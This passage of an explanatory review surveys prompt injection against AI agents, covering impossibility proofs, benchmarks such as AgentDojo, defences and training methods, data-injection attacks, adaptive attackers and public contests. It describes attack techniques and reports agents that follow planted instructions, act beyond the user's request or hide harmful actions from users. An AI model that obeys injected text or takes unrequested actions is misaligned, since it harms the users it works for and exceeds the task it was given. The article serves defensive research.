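Separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than for the same models with conventional embeddings, with little loss of usefulness. Indirect injections also succeeded less often, but average success rates across four tests still ranged from about 5% to 36%. An earlier method called ISE, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings instead of rotating them, did not consistently improve the results.

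In Llama 3.1 8B with the rotation, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy at the start of processing. Yet in one of the tests, injected instructions succeeded 41.3% of the time, against 43.3% without the rotation. The model often followed injected instructions even though the information that they were data was available inside it. More training might well improve this, since Zverev and colleagues deliberately left out training against attacks.

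They tested only single exchanges, where it is clear what counts as data. This is often unclear in an agent's loop. For example, when the model copies a sentence from an email into its own reasoning, someone has to decide which embedding the copy should get.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Several papers from 2026 offer proofs that complete protection is impossible. The proofs establish different results, and none shows that failures must be common.

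*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) is about models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same computation, have no tamper-proof record of where each token came from, and make decisions such as tool calls within that computation. The paper's requirement for these models, called semantic-faithful control, is that two untrusted texts with the same meaning should lead to the same decisions, even if one is in plain English and the other is in an encoding such as base64.

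The argument has three parts. First, trusted and untrusted text share most of their vocabulary, so no method can always tell them apart from the model's internal representations. Second, untrusted text affects the model's decisions, as it must for the model to be useful. Third, the same meaning can be encoded in endlessly many ways, but training covers only a finite number of them, so good behaviour in training cannot guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

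For the first part, Pant and colleagues use a standard formula for the lowest possible error in guessing whether a representation came from trusted or untrusted text:

P = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two kinds of representation are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. The error is above zero whenever TV is below 1. But if TV were 0.98, the best possible classifier would be wrong only 1% of the time, and the proof doesn't rule out a higher TV.

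The last step of the proof is also weaker than it looks. Pant and colleagues show that training cannot guarantee equal behaviour on an encoding the model has never seen, and then conclude that the behaviour there is unequal. But a model trained on a finite number of encodings may still behave equally on a new one. In their small experiment, two models refused the harmful requests in all five attacks.

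Semantic-faithful control is also an odd target, because a model would have it perfectly even if it forwarded the supply contract whenever an email contained a request for it, in any language or encoding. The argument still supports the more modest claim that training a model of this kind cannot by itself provide a guarantee. The paper's argument does not cover systems in which software outside the model authorises the tool calls.

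Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a narrower defence, a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They prove that no wrapper can do all of the following:

- make similar changes to similar prompts (continuity)
- leave safe prompts as they are
- make every prompt safe

Suppose each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe below 0.5. The wrapper has to leave prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If its output never jumps suddenly as the prompt changes, it must also leave unchanged some prompt scoring exactly 0.5, which by definition is not safe. The proof requires the space of prompts to have no gaps, so that one can move gradually from safe to unsafe prompts.

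A prompt exactly on the line between safe and unsafe poses little danger. To show that some clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues have to assume that the danger score rises faster near the line than the wrapper can lower it. They checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the mathematics is probably sound. But the theorem does not apply to a filter that blocks an email outright, because its output jumps suddenly. As Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem also does not apply to training, changes to the model's architecture, checks on the model's output or human review. These include most of what a developer would actually do.

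In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) doubt that separating instructions from data is the right goal. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The agent needs to know whether the approval is real, and classifying the sentence as data doesn't help it find out.

Suppose two situations look identical to an agent after it has made every check it can. In one, the approval for a payment is real, and in the other, an attacker has invented it. Because the agent cannot tell them apart, it must pay with the same probability p in both. It therefore wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p and wrongly pays the attacker with probability p. The two error rates add up to 1, so the agent can lower one only by raising the other.

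This proof assumes nothing about language models, and a human clerk with the same two emails would face the same choice. It assumes that such a pair of situations exists, which depends on what the agent can check. An agent that could phone the head of department could tell the two apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede this, but expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision. The argument therefore allows a low overall failure rate if most claims can be checked, or if the agent refuses whatever it can't check and its owner accepts the refusals.

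They also have evidence that existing defences miss the problem. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the user's assistant was already authorised to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors could barely distinguish the versions, if at all. The test was somewhat unfair because the detectors were given only the email and not what the user had authorised.

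The results for agents are more worrying. When users had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to about half the emails. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist prompt injection, replied to more than 85%, so that training did not keep it from taking actions the user hadn't requested. The researchers suspect that the training clashed with their instructions, which allowed both models to act where the user or a verifiable company policy permitted it.

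### The comparison with social engineering

If the agent's problem is the same as the clerk's, perhaps firms should deal with it the same way. OpenAI already classes prompt injection with phishing and scams. Employers know that a bookkeeper can be fooled, so they train her, limit what she can pay on her own, require a second signature on large sums, and accept that some fraud will get through. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a model can't guarantee the rule, provided that it fails rarely and the firm can bear the damage. David C reaches a similar position on technical grounds. He wants developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

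This is sensible as far as it goes, and it fits the invoice agent well. The false account number would fool plenty of people.

Unlike people, copies of a model are all the same, which weakens the comparison between them. A fraudster who writes to a thousand bookkeepers will fool a few, and some of the others will warn their colleagues or call the police. An attacker targeting an agent can buy access to the same model, test emails on it in private until one works, and send only that one. Every firm whose agent runs on that model is then exposed to an email that has already fooled the model, so a low average failure rate is less reassuring.

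Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had an automated attacker write emails until Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a message that its user had not authorised. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. They then gave the best of these emails, unchanged, to agents running on other companies' models. The emails worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4, 89% on GPT-5.2 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro.

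An attack that works on one copy of a model may fail on another, because each agent has different standing instructions, tools and messages in its context window, and a model's output is usually partly random. Having identical copies also helps the defender somewhat, because a developer who learns of an attack can retrain the model once and protect every customer, which no employer can do with its staff. But the developer has to learn of the attack first, and an attacker who rehearses in private and steals modest sums may be hard to detect.

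## Tests with fixed attacks

The proofs don't show how often a model will obey a planted instruction in practice. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks and attacks that anyone can run on any model. Most prompt injection benchmarks use fixed attacks, in which the planted text is written in advance and is the same for every model and defence.

### How AgentDojo works

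*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most later studies use. It has four simulated environments: an office with email, a calendar and files; an account on Slack, a messaging service; a travel agency; and a bank. Each has invented data, working tools, a list of user tasks and a list of attacker's goals. The bank is close to the bookkeeper's situation. One user task there is to pay the bill in a certain file, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

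AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment. The bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals make 144 test cases, and the four environments together had 629. A later release added goals to the office and raised the total to 949. Each case has three steps:

1. The software puts the attacker's goal, in a fixed form of words, into something that an outsider could have written and that the agent has to read for its task, such as the bill.
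2. The agent receives the user's task and works until it stops.
3. Two short programs inspect the result. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and the other whether it did what the attacker wanted.

Debenedetti and colleagues used programs instead of a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

- **Task success without attack:** the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody has tampered with the data.
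- **Task success under attack:** the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate:** the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

An agent that never calls a tool has an attack success rate of zero, so the last figure means little without the other two.

InjecAgent (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) came slightly earlier. It tests what the model does after receiving one prepared tool output, so the model never has to plan. *INFUSE* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, gives InjecAgent's main limitation as its restriction to single, simulated tool calls. Agent Security Bench, another early benchmark, covered more kinds of attack, such as poisoned memory.

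Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings of the attack on GPT-4o. Three of them, including the one from InjecAgent and a plain request to ignore previous instructions, succeeded in fewer than 6% of cases. The fourth was a message signed with the user's name, telling the agent to do something else before the original task. It succeeded in 47.7% of cases. (One table in the paper gives 57.7%, probably a misprint, since choosing the best of the four wordings for each case gave only 57.6%.) Using the wrong name for the user or the model cut the message's success by about half.

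Better models were easier to attack in 2024. GPT-4o completed 69% of the user tasks, while Command R+ completed 25% and did what the attacker wanted in only 1% of cases. Weak models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

### Newer models

That pattern has not lasted. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), whose current version includes models from 2026, reports attack success rates on AgentDojo of 20.4% for GPT-4o, 2.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2% for GPT-5. On AgentDojo's usual goals, *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026) reports 0.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The highest rate among its seven models was 2.2%, for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on roughly 130 cases, so one or two successful attacks account for most of the differences between the models.

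Rates from different papers are hard to compare. GPT-4o's rate was 47.7% in the original study but 20.4% in Chen and colleagues' tests, which may have used a different benchmark release, model version or prompts.

The improvement is still far too large to be an artefact of the method, but it's less clear what the newer models have learned. Chen and colleagues also tested them with the harmless probes Zverev and colleagues used to measure separation, strengthened with six attack techniques. GPT-5 followed 52.6% of these and Gemini 3 Pro 74.6%, so these models do not generally disregard instructions in data. They may have learned to recognise requests that look like attacks, or their developers may have trained them mainly against requests that could do harm. Either would protect the supply contract from a clumsy email, but neither would mean the models have learned that tool outputs have no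 authority.

### Marking, repeating and detecting

Many defences leave the model as it is and change its prompt or check its inputs and actions. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, compared their own defence with a range of others on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, using AgentDojo's 949 cases. They used three fixed attacks:

- **Important Instructions:** an urgent message that presents the attacker's goal as a necessary first step.
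- **Tool Knowledge:** text in the style of documentation, which names the tools and arguments the attacker wants the agent to use.
- **InjecAgent:** a short command to override the task, placed in a field that normally holds facts.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-Max, averaged over the three attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack | Attack success |
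|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.6% | 57.7% | 33.2% |
| Delimiting | Marks where outside text begins and ends | 85.6% | 60.3% | 28.1% |
| Repeat Prompt | Repeats the user's task around outside text | 87.6% | 60.6% | 29.8% |
| DeBERTa detector | Checks tool outputs with a small classifier | 54.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% |
| Tool Filter | Allows only a short list of tools | 6.2% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| IPIGuard | Restricts which calls may follow which | 77.3% | 67.5% | 8.8% |
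| Task Shield | Blocks steps that do not serve the user's task | 76.3% | 50.3% | 5.7% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a masked prompt and compares | 74.2% | 41.1% | 1.7% |
| CausalArmor | Cleans passages with too much influence on the agent | 69.1% | 53.4% | 12.0% |
| AttriGuard | Checks each call against a rerun with weakened outside text | 76.3% | 74.9% | 7.3% |
| AgentSentry | Cleans outside text when it seems to have caused an action | 80.4% | 82.5% | 0.0% |

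Zhang and colleagues seem to have tested each attack in different environments. The published percentages are consistent with 665 cases for Important Instructions (the size of the office and Slack sets combined), 140 for Tool Knowledge (the travel set) and 144 for InjecAgent (the bank set). Tool Knowledge may therefore look strong on Qwen3-Max (60.7% without a defence) partly because of the travel tasks.

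**Delimiting** means putting special marks around each tool output and instructing the model never to obey anything between them. It adds almost no overhead, but on GPT-4o it did not reduce the average attack success rate, which went from 26.2% to 27.3%. Task success without attack fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. The lack of benefit is perhaps unsurprising, since the marks give the model little information beyond what the tool label already provides.

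**Repeating the user's task** works somewhat better and, unlike most defences, makes the agent more useful. It raised GPT-4o's task success without attack to 84.5% and lowered attack success to 18.6%. It may help because it puts the user's words after the planted text, which Debenedetti and colleagues found works best near the end of a tool output. It did little against the Tool Knowledge attack on Qwen3-Max, where 57.1% of attacks still succeeded. An attacker who expects the repetition can also word the planted text to get around it.

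**Detectors** are classifiers that look for planted instructions in tool outputs before the model reads them. Their main problem is false alarms. The DeBERTa detector interfered with 61 to 65% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. If one task in a thousand contained an attack, a detector with a 64% false alarm rate would disrupt about 640 ordinary tasks for every attack it had a chance to catch. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a similar result for a different detector, PIGuard, on the newer model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time with no defence. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but it also lowered task success without an attack from 89.5% to 54.4%.

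AgentSentry avoids much of this loss by letting the agent continue after it finds something suspicious. After each tool output, it reruns the model with variations of the user's request and the outside text, without carrying out any calls. If removing the instructions from the outside text makes the planned action disappear while the user's request stays the same, AgentSentry treats the outside text as the cause of the action. The agent then continues with a version of the text that keeps the facts but not the instructions. In the 560 office cases on Qwen3-Max, AgentSentry let no attacks through and completed 92.3% of tasks under attack. A version that stopped at each alarm also let no attacks through, but completed only 55.4% of tasks.

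AgentSentry let through none of the 949 attacks on any of the three models, but it interfered with 2 to 5% of ordinary tasks. It also increased the time an ordinary task took on Qwen3-Max from 17 to 38 seconds and used two and a half times as many tokens. Developers who compare their own defence with others usually have more practice setting up their own, so the gap between AgentSentry and AttriGuard may be smaller than it looks.

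The age of the models matters more. Without a defence, their average attack success rates were between 26% and 39%, but many current models are near 1% on AgentDojo's usual goals. By this measure, a defence can do little to improve those models, and it still has drawbacks.

### Training the model

Developers can also train a model to resist these attacks. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to prioritize some message roles over others, with tool outputs at the bottom. OpenAI's models also changed in other ways between versions, so the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5 doesn't isolate the effect of such training.

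Open research gives cleaner comparisons. StruQ, another method from 2024, puts untrusted text in a message type of its own, uses software to stop the text from breaking out of it, and then trains the model to follow instructions only from the other types. SecAlign keeps this format but changes the training. It takes an ordinary request with some data, for example a request for a recipe and the word "omelette", and adds an unrelated instruction to the data, such as a question about the origins of yoga. The model then sees a good answer y⁺, which gives the recipe, and a bad answer y⁻, which discusses yoga. Training minimises

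L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here x is the whole prompt, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀ is the same probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the recipe relative to that of the yoga answer.

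Chen and colleagues applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B and found a drawback that earlier tests on smaller models had missed. Their revised method, Meta-SecAlign, removed it.

| Llama 3.3 70B on AgentDojo | Task success, no attack | Task success, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% |
| SecAlign | 6.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% |

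SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. At the start of an AgentDojo task, the last instruction is the user's request, so the model often returned nothing, which largely explains its perfect security score. Meta-SecAlign instead puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. It also uses the model's own earlier answers as the good and bad examples, so that training changes the model's style as little as possible.

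Meta-SecAlign's higher task success is specific to this Llama model, which before the training often failed to make a proper tool call or got stuck repeating calls. On Qwen3.6-27B, the training lowered attack success from 26.7% to 2.2% and task success without attack from 89.7% to 87.6%. This is a good trade-off compared with most of the defences in Zhang and colleagues' test, and the training doesn't make the model more expensive to run. It also made the Llama model better at handling text that merely looks like an instruction. When Chen and colleagues asked for paraphrases of commands, the trained model paraphrased 78.9% correctly, against 19.8% for the untrained model, which tended to carry out the commands instead.

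Successors from 2026 train against stronger attacks or extend the method to models that reason before answering. One of them, *SecOPD* (2026), examined 46 mathematics problems that the model had solved before training and got wrong afterwards. Only four were real errors of reasoning. In 20, the model switched to an unrelated problem in its final answer.

SecAlign's examples also limit what the model learns. The planted instruction is picked at random from other requests, so it always asks for something unrelated to the task. A model can do well on such examples by ignoring whatever seems out of place. A reply to an email doesn't seem out of place, which may help to explain why the SecAlign model in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test answered most of the emails it had been asked only to summarise.

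### Planted facts

A false account number isn't out of place either, and it contains no instruction that the agent could refuse to follow. In July 2026, Choi, Kim and colleagues tested attacks of this general kind in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*.

A tool output mixes facts the tool supplies, such as an email sender's address, with text an outsider wrote, such as the email's body. In agent data injection, the attacker's text imitates the format of the tool output, so the model mistakes part of the body for something the tool supplied. The agent still does the user's task, but with the attacker's data.

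Choi and colleagues describe the difference from an ordinary planted instruction in a pair of formulas. Let M(I, T, U) be what the model does with instructions I, tool-supplied data T and outsiders' text U, and let A be the attacker's addition. A planted instruction succeeds if

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

and agent data injection succeeds if

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

The attacker adds text in the same place in both cases. In the first, the model treats the text as if the user or developer had written it, and in the second, as if the tool had verified it. Training a model to separate I from everything else does not teach it to separate T from U.

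In the first test, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered simple questions about tool outputs, such as who wrote a comment, in 157 test cases. The models gave the attacker's answer 31 to 43% of the time for structured data and 33 to 100% for web pages. The second test added 108 data attacks to AgentDojo and compared them with 935 of its planted instructions, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. Without any added defence, 49.1% of the data attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of the planted instructions.

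Adding defences that look for planted instructions hardly changed this. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, flagged 326 of the 935 planted instructions but none of the data attacks, and the attack success rate with it in use was 50.0%. With AlignmentCheck, which has a second model judge whether each action fits the user's request, the rate was 45.4%. AlignmentCheck passed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one of those 14. This is expected, because paying an invoice fits the bookkeeper's request.

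Adding random, hard-to-guess tags to the field names lowered the attack success rate to 28.7%, while task success without an attack fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. Some defences outside the model did better. One of them, CaMeL, stopped all 108 attacks in a strict version, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, but none had informed his team of a fix.

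Choi and colleagues measured the 49.1% rate on one model from December 2025, using attacks they designed to work and assuming an attacker who knows the format of the tool outputs. The rate also does not carry over directly to the courier's email, where the attacker doesn't need to forge anything. A new account number belongs in the body of an email, and the model correctly treats it as a claim by the sender, so random tags would not help.

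Zhang and colleagues found the same limit in a separate test with attacks designed against AgentSentry. Two attacks got through, and both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. AgentSentry removes instructions from a text but keeps its factual claims, whether or not they are true.

### Other places, goals and wordings

Anyone who runs a fixed test has to choose where to plant the text, what it should make the agent do, and how to word it. Changing any of these can change the result.

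In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo with identical planted text, once in a tool's output and once in its description. Gemini 3 Flash did what the attacker wanted 8.8% of the time when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, the model that was safer in one test was less safe in the other. For most models, however, testing only tool outputs did not miss a large weakness, and for half of them it understated the higher of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points or less. Repeating the user's task and marking outside text helped much less against text in tool descriptions than against text in tool outputs.

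The attacker's goal affects how often attacks succeed against the best current models. *On Task, Off Track* compared AgentDojo's usual goals with "near-target" ones, where the attacker wants an incorrect result close to what the user asked for. The table gives the attack success rates for one attempt and for three.

| Model | Usual goals, one attempt | Usual goals, three attempts | Near-target, one attempt | Near-target, three attempts |
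|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 1.6% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 21.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 perform almost equally on the usual goals, but GPT-5.6 Sol fails about four times as often on near-target goals. Some of these failures would be harmless in practice. For an agent that pays invoices, though, the main danger is an attack that leaves the payment correct except for one detail.

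AgentDojo also gives models little reason to follow instructions in tool outputs. A defence that teaches a model to ignore all such instructions could therefore do well on AgentDojo and still be useless to a programmer whose agent has to follow a project's README. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark, has longer tasks and, according to *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties.

Task length also matters. AgentDojo's attacks mostly take effect soon after the agent reads them. Zhang and colleagues built 96 longer tasks, in which the planted text took effect later or was spread over several documents, and 11 attacks got past AgentSentry.

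Even a perfect score on a fixed test is weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.39% for the attack success rate when no attack succeeds in 949 cases. This assumes the cases are independent samples of the attacks an agent will meet. But they combine only 35 attacker goals with three wordings, and real attackers do not choose their emails at random. AgentDojo's attacks have also been public since 2024, so developers can train against them, deliberately or not.

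Wording may be the easiest thing for an attacker to change. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) wrote by hand several rewordings of a known attack in which a web page tries to get an agent to reveal a secret. Against a model that had resisted the original every time, the rewordings succeeded 52% of the time on average, with some never working and others always working. They calculate that an attacker who tried three of the rewordings would succeed about 96% of the time.

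## Tests with attackers who adapt

Rahman and Kim wrote their rewordings by hand, but a real attacker can keep rewording for as long as the potential gain is worth the effort. Security researchers call attackers adaptive if they know the defence and revise the attack until it works.

Testing a defense on a list of known attacks shows little about how it will do against an attacker who adapts. Suppose the bookkeeper's developer installs a detector that catches every planted instruction in AgentDojo. The attacker can often get the same detector, test drafts of his email on it, and send one that it doesn't flag. The detector's perfect score applies only to the attacks in AgentDojo, which he has no reason to use. Training a model on known attacks has the same weakness if the model learns to recognize only those attacks.

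### Twelve defences tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tried to break twelve published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of the defences. Two of the twelve are meant to stop users from getting harmful content from a model. The other ten address prompt injection, including marking outside text, repeating the user's task, MELON, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

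All the attackers worked in a loop: they proposed a text, scored how close it came to working, kept the best drafts and revised them. In one version, a language model wrote the drafts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it after each round to make it better at attacking the specific defence. In another, which the researchers call search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier drafts after reading how the agent had reacted, while a second model scored each draft from 1 to 10. The researchers tried a third method, which calculates changes to the text from the target model's internal values, on only one defence. It worked, but they consider such methods unreliable. They also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

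The search ran on 80 cases from AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel environments, and could query the agent up to 800 times in each case. Nasr and colleagues left out the banking environment, which is closest to the bookkeeper's situation, because they thought it less realistic. The table compares the search's success rate with that of AgentDojo's standard fixed attack.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
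|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's task) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

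GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack even without a defence, but the search succeeded against it in about half to four-fifths of cases. A developer who ran only the fixed test would have missed this weakness.

Chen and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of about 2% for Meta-SecAlign on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past both StruQ and Data Sentinel every time. Data Sentinel checks whether a text can distract a model from repeating a secret key, and its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

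Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks comes from the number of tries, since the fixed attack gets one and the search could have up to 800. But the search rarely needed that many. When it succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of 13 queries, and the defences raised this to between 14 and 46. Meta-SecAlign's training raised the median from 14 to 37. Even with these increases, an attacker can automate a few dozen queries with little effort.

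Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. Their figures are a little more favourable, because marking text by source lowered the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. Results vary a lot between runs, so some of this difference may be luck. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

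People did better than the automated search. On the 29 cases that both attempted, the contest entrants between them succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual entrant among those who tried all 29 had a success rate of 75%. Nobody had told the entrants which models they were attacking or whether a defence was running.

The researchers did not test CaMeL or other designs in which the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any outside text. In most of their cases, an attack on such a design would fail however it was worded. They add that these designs suit only some tasks. Their results are therefore evidence against relying on a model to recognise or resist an attack, but not against every kind of defence.

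### Public competitions

The security company Gray Swan has also run two public contests, with support from AI companies and government institutes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed at least once in every kind of task in the contest, though Claude models resisted the attacks best.

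Entrants could attack directly, as the agent's user, or indirectly, through data that the agent would read. Direct attacks worked in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. When the aim was to make the agent take a forbidden action, direct attacks worked in 4.2% of sessions and indirect attacks in 36.8%. Entrants chose their own methods, so this is not a controlled comparison. Developers may until then have trained their models mainly against hostile users, which would explain the difference.

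*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest that allowed only indirect attacks. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful without any sign of it in the final answer to the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent mail.

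| Model | Attack success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

The table shows the best and worst of the 13 models, along with two smaller Claude models. The concealment rule makes all of them look safer than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, and the more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, did so 1 to 3% of the time.

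A model that resists most attempts can also be vulnerable in many scenarios. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants found a successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues then replayed a sample of the successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a firm uses would therefore do best to develop attacks on the most robust model available.

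### Developers' own figures

Anthropic reports prompt injection results in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, and often gives separate rates for different numbers of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which includes rival models' results on a Gray Swan benchmark. These figures are from July 2026.

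| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were almost level on AgentDojo's usual goals, but in this test the attacker is ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, which favours its own models, but an outside firm built the test. The ranking also matches the results of the competitions, in which Claude models did best.

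The benchmark may be easier than a live contest. Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest also called IPI, and they built a benchmark from recorded attacks. If this is that benchmark, the 15 attempts are 15 old attacks, with no attacker learning from each failure.

The available results for Gemini are older. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which attack success rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%. Dziemian and colleagues found that 16% of their recorded attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google clearly made progress between the two models.

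Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface and used extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The chance that at least one attack succeeded within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

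Later models are much better at resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers had no success against an Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that this model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the document.

Smaller models are also catching up. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for quick, repetitive work, largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. Most of these tests ran without production safeguards. Haiku 5.5 was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly when it operated a graphical interface.

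### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI attacks its own products much as Nasr and colleagues attacked published defences. Its web browser, Atlas, has an agent mode that reads pages, clicks and types as the user would. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to find injections that work on this agent.

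The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the Atlas agent would produce in response. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before finalizing it. OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so this attacker has an advantage over criminals.

This attacker found injections that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asks for an out-of-office reply. The agent finds a planted email in the inbox and sends the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf.

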